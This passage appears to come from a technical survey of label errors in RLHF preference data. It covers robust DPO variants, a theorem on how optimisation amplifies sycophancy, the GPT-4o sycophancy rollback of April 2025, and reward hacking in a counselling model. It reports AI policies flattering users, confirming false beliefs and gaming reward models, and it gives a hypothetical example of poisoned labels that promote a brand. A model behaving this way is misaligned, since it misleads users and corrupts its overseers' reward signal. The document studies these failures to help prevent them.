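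|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 72.8% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 63.6% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 44.1% |

When labels are replaced at random, about three in seven reverse direction, one in seven become ties, and the rest keep their original direction. The replacements are as uninformative as coin flips, so replacing 50% of labels is comparable to reversing 25%. With 75% replaced, the model was still right on most comparisons but was close to guessing on the hard chat questions, so an average score can hide the loss of distinctions that are difficult to teach.

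In a second test, moving every label up or down one level left accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.6% against 84.3% without noise. This test doesn't support Afsharrad and colleagues' claim that the model absorbs systematic biases, because each label moved in a random direction. The moves were also too small to reverse a preference, though they could turn a slight one into a tie. Accuracy dipped to 80.8% when only 75% of labels were moved, so differences of three or four points between runs may well be chance.

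In the scaling study by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the gold model's choice. The best achievable gold score still grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though the fit was slightly looser, explaining 95% of the variation for the smallest reward model, down from 99%. These figures describe the shape of the curve and don't measure how much the noise reduced quality. The noise was also unusually benign because the researchers drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Most of the wrong labels were therefore on close comparisons, and the reward model's training already assumes that kind of variation.

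The scaling law suggests why large datasets tolerate random errors. If 20% random errors make 300,000 labels only as informative as 108,000 correct ones, the law implies that the reward model loses about 14% of the improvement from growing the dataset from 600 to 300,000 labels. With 40% random errors, it would lose nearly half. This calculation assumes that errors only reduce the amount of information, so it doesn't apply to biases.

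### Training that tolerates errors

Instead of looking for wrong labels, a developer can change the training procedure so that they do less harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a simple version, robust DPO. Written in terms of the margin, with $\ell(\Delta)$ as the ordinary loss and $\ell(-\Delta)$ as the loss for the opposite label, it is

$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\Delta) - e\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2e}$$

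If a fraction $e$ of labels are reversed, the loss can be corrected so that on average it equals the loss that correct labels would have given. With $e = 0.2$, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the reversed label. The developer has to know $e$, and it has to be the same for every comparison. The corrected loss also has no lower limit, because the subtracted term keeps growing as the margin between the two responses' scores widens. A model that memorises its training labels can therefore keep lowering the loss without learning anything useful.

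*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) avoids the need to know $e$ by using a loss for which $\ell(\Delta) + \ell(-\Delta)$ is constant. Random label reversals then only rescale the average loss and add a constant, so the best model stays the same. The logistic loss doesn't have this property. One symmetric alternative is $\sigma(-\Delta)$, but its minimum depends only on which response most people prefer, so the model no longer learns how strong a preference is.

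Neither approach recovers lost information. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* shows this in simulations where the true reward is a weighted sum of features. When 10% to 40% of labels were randomly wrong, ordinary training produced weights that pointed on average 22 degrees away from the true ones, compared with 9 degrees when all labels were correct. The robust methods made the weights' overall size much more accurate, but their weights still pointed about 22 degrees away. The direction matters most for an audit because it determines how responses rank.

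The same paper tests policies on 19,852 comparisons with randomly reversed labels. The table gives win rates against a policy trained with ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels, with a reward model as judge. PLC-DPO and the paper's own method, RW-DPO, both use the policy's margins to estimate which labels are wrong.

| Training method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
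| Robust DPO, given the true error rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The last two methods seem almost unaffected by wrong labels, but finding those labels can't be the main reason. Both methods beat ordinary DPO even when no labels were reversed. PLC-DPO's corrections were spread evenly over right and wrong labels, yet it did as well as RW-DPO, which made 26% to 51% of its corrections to wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the others. These methods may work well for training a policy, but they are poor substitutes for an audit if the developer wants to know which labels are wrong.

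Other methods allow the error rate to vary between comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features such as length to estimate the probability that each label has been reversed. In its experiments with artificially reversed labels, the estimates closely matched the true probabilities. With real labels, though, the method could wrongly attribute a genuine preference for detailed answers to a tendency to make errors on long ones.

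*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity between examples to choose which ones to leave out of training. Its method scores individual responses instead of comparing pairs. Optimal transport matches two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and here it matches labelled examples to the model's predictions. The mismatch is larger if the texts differ in meaning or if the label differs from the predicted score. The developer sets the share of examples to match, and training leaves out the rest. If one response has a low rating but similar responses all have high ones, the method will probably exclude it. A length bias that nearly everyone shares would survive, because similar long responses would have similarly inflated ratings. The paper's guarantee covers only the examples the method keeps, so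 it doesn't protect a minority whose labels are excluded.

Pan and colleagues motivate their method with automated screening that flagged 39% of Anthropic-HH as potentially noisy. The 321,600 items they screened are exactly twice the number of training comparisons, so they evidently labeled each response separately. A poor response can still be the better of the two, so the 39% figure isn't an estimate of how many comparisons are labeled wrongly.

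Wrong labels do more damage when the errors depend on the content of the responses. In another simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, label reversals depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and the features had skewed distributions. With 20% of labels reversed, ordinary training was 24 degrees off and RW-DPO, the best method, was 22 degrees off, compared with 9 degrees with correct labels. With 40% reversed, every method was nearly 60 degrees off.

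## Which label errors lead to reward hacking?

A wrong label contributes to reward hacking only if it distorts a score that the policy learns to exploit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which optimising against a reward model makes an unwanted behaviour more common. The paper studies sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a false belief that the user states or implies, but its main theorem covers any behaviour.

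### How optimisation amplifies a one-sided bias

If training exactly maximised the reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the resulting policy would be a reweighted version of the starting model:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Here $\beta$ measures optimisation pressure, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Let $g$ be 1 if a response shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem is

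$$P_\beta(g=1) - P_0(g=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it have a higher average exponentiated reward, $e^{\beta r}$, under the starting model than those that don't.

In one of the paper's prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. Suppose the starting model has only two responses, agreeing with the user (20% of the time) and correcting them (80%). If annotators choose the agreeing response with probability $q$, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ above the correction. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of agreement by $\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^\beta$.

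Suppose that 35% of the time, careful annotators would choose the response that agrees with the user over the one that corrects them, perhaps because the correction is curt. Reversing a fifth of all labels at random raises that share to 41%. Reversing the same number, but only among labels that favoured the correction, raises it to 55%. The table shows how often the optimised policy agrees with the user, starting from 20%.

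| Labels | Annotators choose agreement | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 35% | 12% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% reversed at random | 41% | 15% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 20% reversed, all towards agreement | 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |

With random errors, the policy still learns to correct the user, but more slowly, and extra pressure compensates for this, whereas extra pressure makes the policy worse when the errors are one-sided. The theorem gives the same result for the last row at $\beta = 5$. The exponentiated rewards are 2.73 and 1, the covariance is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1.73 = 0.276$, and $Z$ is 1.345. Dividing the covariance by $Z$ gives a rise of 21 percentage points.

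A small bias in the labels does more harm with best-of-N, because the method uses only the order of the scores. If responses that agree with the user score even slightly higher, best-of-N picks one whenever one appears among the N responses. With N = 16, that happens 97% of the time, whether annotators favoured agreement by 51 to 49 or by 90 to 10.

Because the theorem involves an exponential, a few overrated responses can also outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 1% of agreeing responses score 4 and the rest score 0. Agreement falls from 20% to 12% at $\beta = 1$, which a developer testing the policy under light optimisation would see as an improvement, but it rises to 51% at $\beta = 2$.

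### From annotators' choices to the reward model's scores

Shapira and colleagues then trace the difference in scores back to the labels, assuming unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score. The comparisons that matter are mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response, and then average over pairs:

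$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing} \succ \text{correcting})}{1 - P(\text{agreeing} \succ \text{correcting})}\right]$$

If annotators' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, $B$ equals the average score of agreeing responses minus that of corrections. When this difference is positive, weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic. If the Bradley-Terry model fits only approximately, a large enough $B$ still guarantees that agreeing responses score higher on average. For example, if all preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by two percentage points on average, $B$ has to exceed 0.22, which corresponds to a preference of about 56 to 44.

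An auditor worried about sycophancy could therefore start with the mixed pairs, which may be a small part of the dataset. Counting how often agreement wins can give a different answer from calculating $B$. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 2% of the time because it endorses something very dangerous. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but $B$ is slightly negative because the lopsided losses count heavily. Very weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer. At $\beta = 1$, agreement would rise from 20% to 25%, because the policy would drop the dangerous response and keep the others. In this case the win rate predicts the effect of ordinary optimisation pressure better than $B$ does.

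The paper also conjectures that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat will tend to prefer the response that says so, while an independent annotator may know better. The paper doesn't test this conjecture, but it matters for Anthropic-HH, where crowdworkers judged responses to their own messages. An auditor could test it by having other people relabel a sample of mixed pairs.

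### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's previous one. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

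The reward models favoured the correction on the other 60–70% of prompts. With best-of-N sampling, a different language model became more sycophantic as N grew on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic where it scored lower, as expected. This test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the responses, so the result mainly shows that the gap carries over from one model's responses to another's. A version of the second language model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from. This evidence is more independent, but it comes from a single pair of models.

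The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may also differ in style. For example, the agreeing responses may sound more encouraging. The authors acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. They also didn't examine any labels, so their claim that annotators' bias causes the gap rests on the theorem and on earlier evidence that people tend to prefer responses matching the user's views.

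Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is

$$c = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ for agreeing and correcting responses. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one this produces is closest to the uncorrected policy. In the two-response example with one-sided errors, $c$ is 0.20, exactly the gap between the scores. The penalty brings agreement back to the starting 20%, whereas correct labels would have reduced it to 1% at $\beta = 5$. It prevents the bias from doing harm but doesn't recover what the annotators failed to teach.

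The authors haven't tested this version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The penalty also requires a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief, and they note that a policy trained against it may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Errors that do little harm, and some that help

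The exact optimum shows where training would end but not how it gets there. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study the path taken by policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version of their setting, each response has its own adjustable logit, a number that determines its probability, and training changes it at the rate

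$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward.

Two kinds of error matter little under this equation. The first is scoring a poor response too low. Its logit falls whenever it scores below the average, so the size of the error makes little difference. Underrating the best response does matter. The second is any error on a very improbable response, because the factor $\pi(y)$ makes that response's contribution tiny whatever its score. Shang and colleagues prove that errors confined to improbable responses leave the trained policy almost unchanged. However, the maximum probability their proof allows for these responses shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is weak for long runs.

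Other errors help by keeping the policy from getting stuck on mediocre responses. In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 50%, and three bad ones have −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so the mediocre response's logit initially grows at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the best one's at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and stalls there. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.9. The best response's logit then grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 while the mediocre one's shrinks, and the policy moves directly towards the best response. This error saves more training time when the best response is rarer at the start.

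By the same reasoning, two kinds of error are harmful. Scoring a bad response above the best one can cause reward hacking. Giving a middling score to a common bad response can delay learning, even if it never becomes the policy's most likely response.

The researchers tested whether these distinctions matter in practice by adjusting ranking accuracy, the standard measure of how often a reward model puts the better response first. Their harm-aware version doesn't penalize a misranking if the worse response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. They trained four language models against 13 reward models, using another reward model to supply the true rewards, and checked which measure better predicted the gain in true reward. Harm-aware accuracy was usually the better predictor, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight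 to improbable responses didn't reliably improve the predictions.

In their detailed results, the effect of a reward model depends on the policy trained against it. One reward model ranked 82.8% of test pairs correctly. Training against it raised the true reward of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.22 and cut that of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.95. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the least accurate of the 13 reward models (77.8%) produced a bigger gain than the most accurate one (86.4%). An auditor therefore can't assume that removing wrong labels will improve every policy, even if it makes the reward model more accurate.

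The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a neural network. It is also about errors in scores rather than labels. One wrong label changes the scores of many similar responses, so it could cause both harmful and beneficial score errors.

### Three criteria for a dangerous label error

Put together, the two analyses suggest that a label error is dangerous if it leans the same way as many others, attaches to a feature the policy can produce, and raises the score of responses the policy already gives with some probability. The approximation that Shapira and colleagues derive for weak optimisation includes all three. If the policy shows a feature with probability $p$, and responses with the feature score $\Delta$ higher on average, the feature becomes more common by about

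$$\beta\, p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

Errors that cancel out leave $\Delta$ unchanged in direction. A feature the policy can't produce has $p = 0$.

The relevant probability is that of the feature, not of any particular response. Nearly every complete response is improbable, but thousands of different responses can share a feature such as excessive length. The policy then applies what it learns about one of these responses to the others.

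Experiments that planted biases in automated judges provide some evidence for the third criterion. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy learned to exploit a judge's biases toward particular words and toward self-praise on both datasets tested, but it didn't exploit a tone bias on one dataset or a format bias on the other. The researchers suggest that the behaviours rewarded by those two biases were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available, but they didn't test this by making the behaviours more common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatically checked rewards, similarly concludes that a policy too weak to produce an exploit can't use it.

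Training the reward model and the language model on separate data weakened the poisoning in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments. The same criterion may explain why, since a language model that never trained on the planted responses is presumably less likely to produce them.

The table applies the criteria to four kinds of error. The ranking is an inference from the theory, and nobody appears to have tested it by inserting all four into preference data and optimising policies against the resulting reward models.

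| Error | Leans one way? | Can the policy produce the feature? | Does it already do so? | Inferred danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length bias | Yes | Yes, on almost any prompt | Often | Highest |
| Flattery | Yes | Yes, mainly when users state a view or share their work | Sometimes | High |
| Error on a rare topic | Yes, if deliberate or due to a shared misconception | Yes, on that topic | Seldom | Low overall, possibly high on the topic |
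| Random slip | No | Yes | Often | Lowest per label |

Length ranks first because it varies on nearly every prompt, so $p(1-p)$ is large almost everywhere. Flattery affects fewer prompts but may do more harm on each, since it can confirm a dangerous belief rather than just waste time as padding does. The ranking measures only how readily a policy will exploit an error, so a developer would still have to weigh the consequences.

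The two theories conflict when the topic is rare. In the earlier example of the annotator who promotes a supplement brand on insomnia prompts, suppose the starting model recommends the brand in one of every 1,000 insomnia responses, and the sabotaged reward model scores those responses 2 points higher. At $\beta = 5$, the exact optimum would recommend the brand in 96% of insomnia responses. But if a training run samples 100,000 responses and 2% of them are about insomnia, the brand would appear about twice before the policy began to change. Whether the policy finds the exploit then depends largely on luck. It is more likely to do so in a longer run, or if the starting model mentions the brand more often.

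Random slips also do some harm. They add chance errors to a reward model's scores, and a policy optimized for high scores will find responses whose scores are too high.

Rewards assigned at random don't covary with anything, so by the covariance theorem the exact optimum would on average leave the policy unchanged. Yet according to *Checking the Checkers*, training a mathematical version of the language model Qwen2.5 on random rewards raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on a newer test, and other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The training algorithm may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, or the model may have seen the benchmark's questions before. An improved benchmark score after an audit could have similar causes.

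### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model involved feedback from users rather than labels from paid annotators. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

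OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post about reversing the update, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

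The explanation fits the theory, because a modest change in the weights of the reward signals can reverse a policy's direction even if no labels change. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 above agreement and user ratings score agreement 0.8 above corrections. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, corrections come out 0.11 ahead. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, agreement comes out 0.02 ahead, and optimisation starts to favour agreement.

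The ratings may not have been label errors, because a user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may well stand by that rating on review. An audit only for labels that people would withdraw could therefore have missed these ratings, while influence scores computed with a validation set about sycophancy might have flagged them. These users also rated responses to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes rewards more sycophantic.

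OpenAI's usual checks didn't prevent the release. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users. The trial partly measured the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so it could miss the same problems. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results.

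### Hacking a retrained reward model

Developers can try to fix a reward model by finding what policies exploit and adding data to counter it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this for a model that acts as a clinical counsellor in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their original reward model learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' annotations. When they trained a policy against it, the reward kept rising, but the policy's score on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.4.

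During a second training run, a language model read samples of the policy's replies and listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once. The researchers then built about 15,000 new comparisons, each preferring a reply with none of these habits to a reply with at least one. They retrained the reward model on the old and new data, but its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. A new policy hacked it too. As the reward climbed, the benchmark score again rose and then fell.

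The researchers describe the exploits in the new run as mostly different from the earlier ones. Some are clearly new, such as one-word sign-offs. But several of the 15 habits on the new list seem similar to earlier ones, including stacked questions, menus of options, long explanations of why a technique works and elaborate restatements of what the patient said. Retraining may have left some of the old biases partly in place, and we can't tell from the nearly identical test accuracy whether it did.

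The new comparisons may have contributed, because every preferred reply had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model. The new data could therefore pass on any of that model's biases that weren't on the list. The study added comparisons without correcting or removing any labels, and it covered only one task with private data. It is good evidence that patching known exploits isn't enough, but only indirect evidence about audits.

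Monitoring the policy during training and penalising each habit soon after it appeared was more effective. When Baldo and colleagues did this, the benchmark score averaged 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39 without penalties. The method requires a second language model to judge every response, and it can only detect habits the policy has already begun to show.

### How much reward hacking could an audit prevent?

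Many of the habits in the counselling study couldn't have shown up as label errors. Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A psychologist who preferred a reply beginning with "Okay" made no mistake. The problem is the repetition across replies, which a label on a single comparison can't record, so an auditor could review every comparison perfectly and find nothing to correct.

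An optimised policy may also favour responses that were rare or absent among the original comparisons, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. No label directly constrains the scores of these responses, so correcting labels affects them only through how the reward model generalises. This helps explain the reward hacking that Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw with error-free labels.

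Wrong labels make reward hacking worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares reward models trained with no label noise and with 25% random noise, on datasets of 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Reward hacking appeared in some cases without noise, but it was more pronounced with noise and with smaller datasets. The two effects are probably related, because by the formula in the previous section, 80,000 labels with a quarter reversed at random carry about as much information as 20,000 correct ones. An audit that removes random errors should therefore reduce reward hacking about as much as collecting more labels would, and a developer could choose whichever costs less.

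An audit helps most with one-sided bias, because collecting more labels from the same annotators won't reduce it. The likely benefit depends on how much of the reward model's preference for a feature comes from wrong labels. If annotators favour long answers because they skim, correcting their labels removes the source of the incentive to write long answers. But the reward model can also learn to reward length from entirely correct labels, if long answers in the dataset really were better on average. The policy can then write longer answers that are no better.

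No published study appears to measure what share of reward hacking comes from label errors. The noise experiments give a rough idea of the share from random errors, because a perfect audit could remove the difference between the noisy and clean curves. For one-sided errors, which the theory suggests are the most dangerous, researchers have measured detection rates and the accuracy of retrained reward models, but not how much an audit reduces reward hacking.
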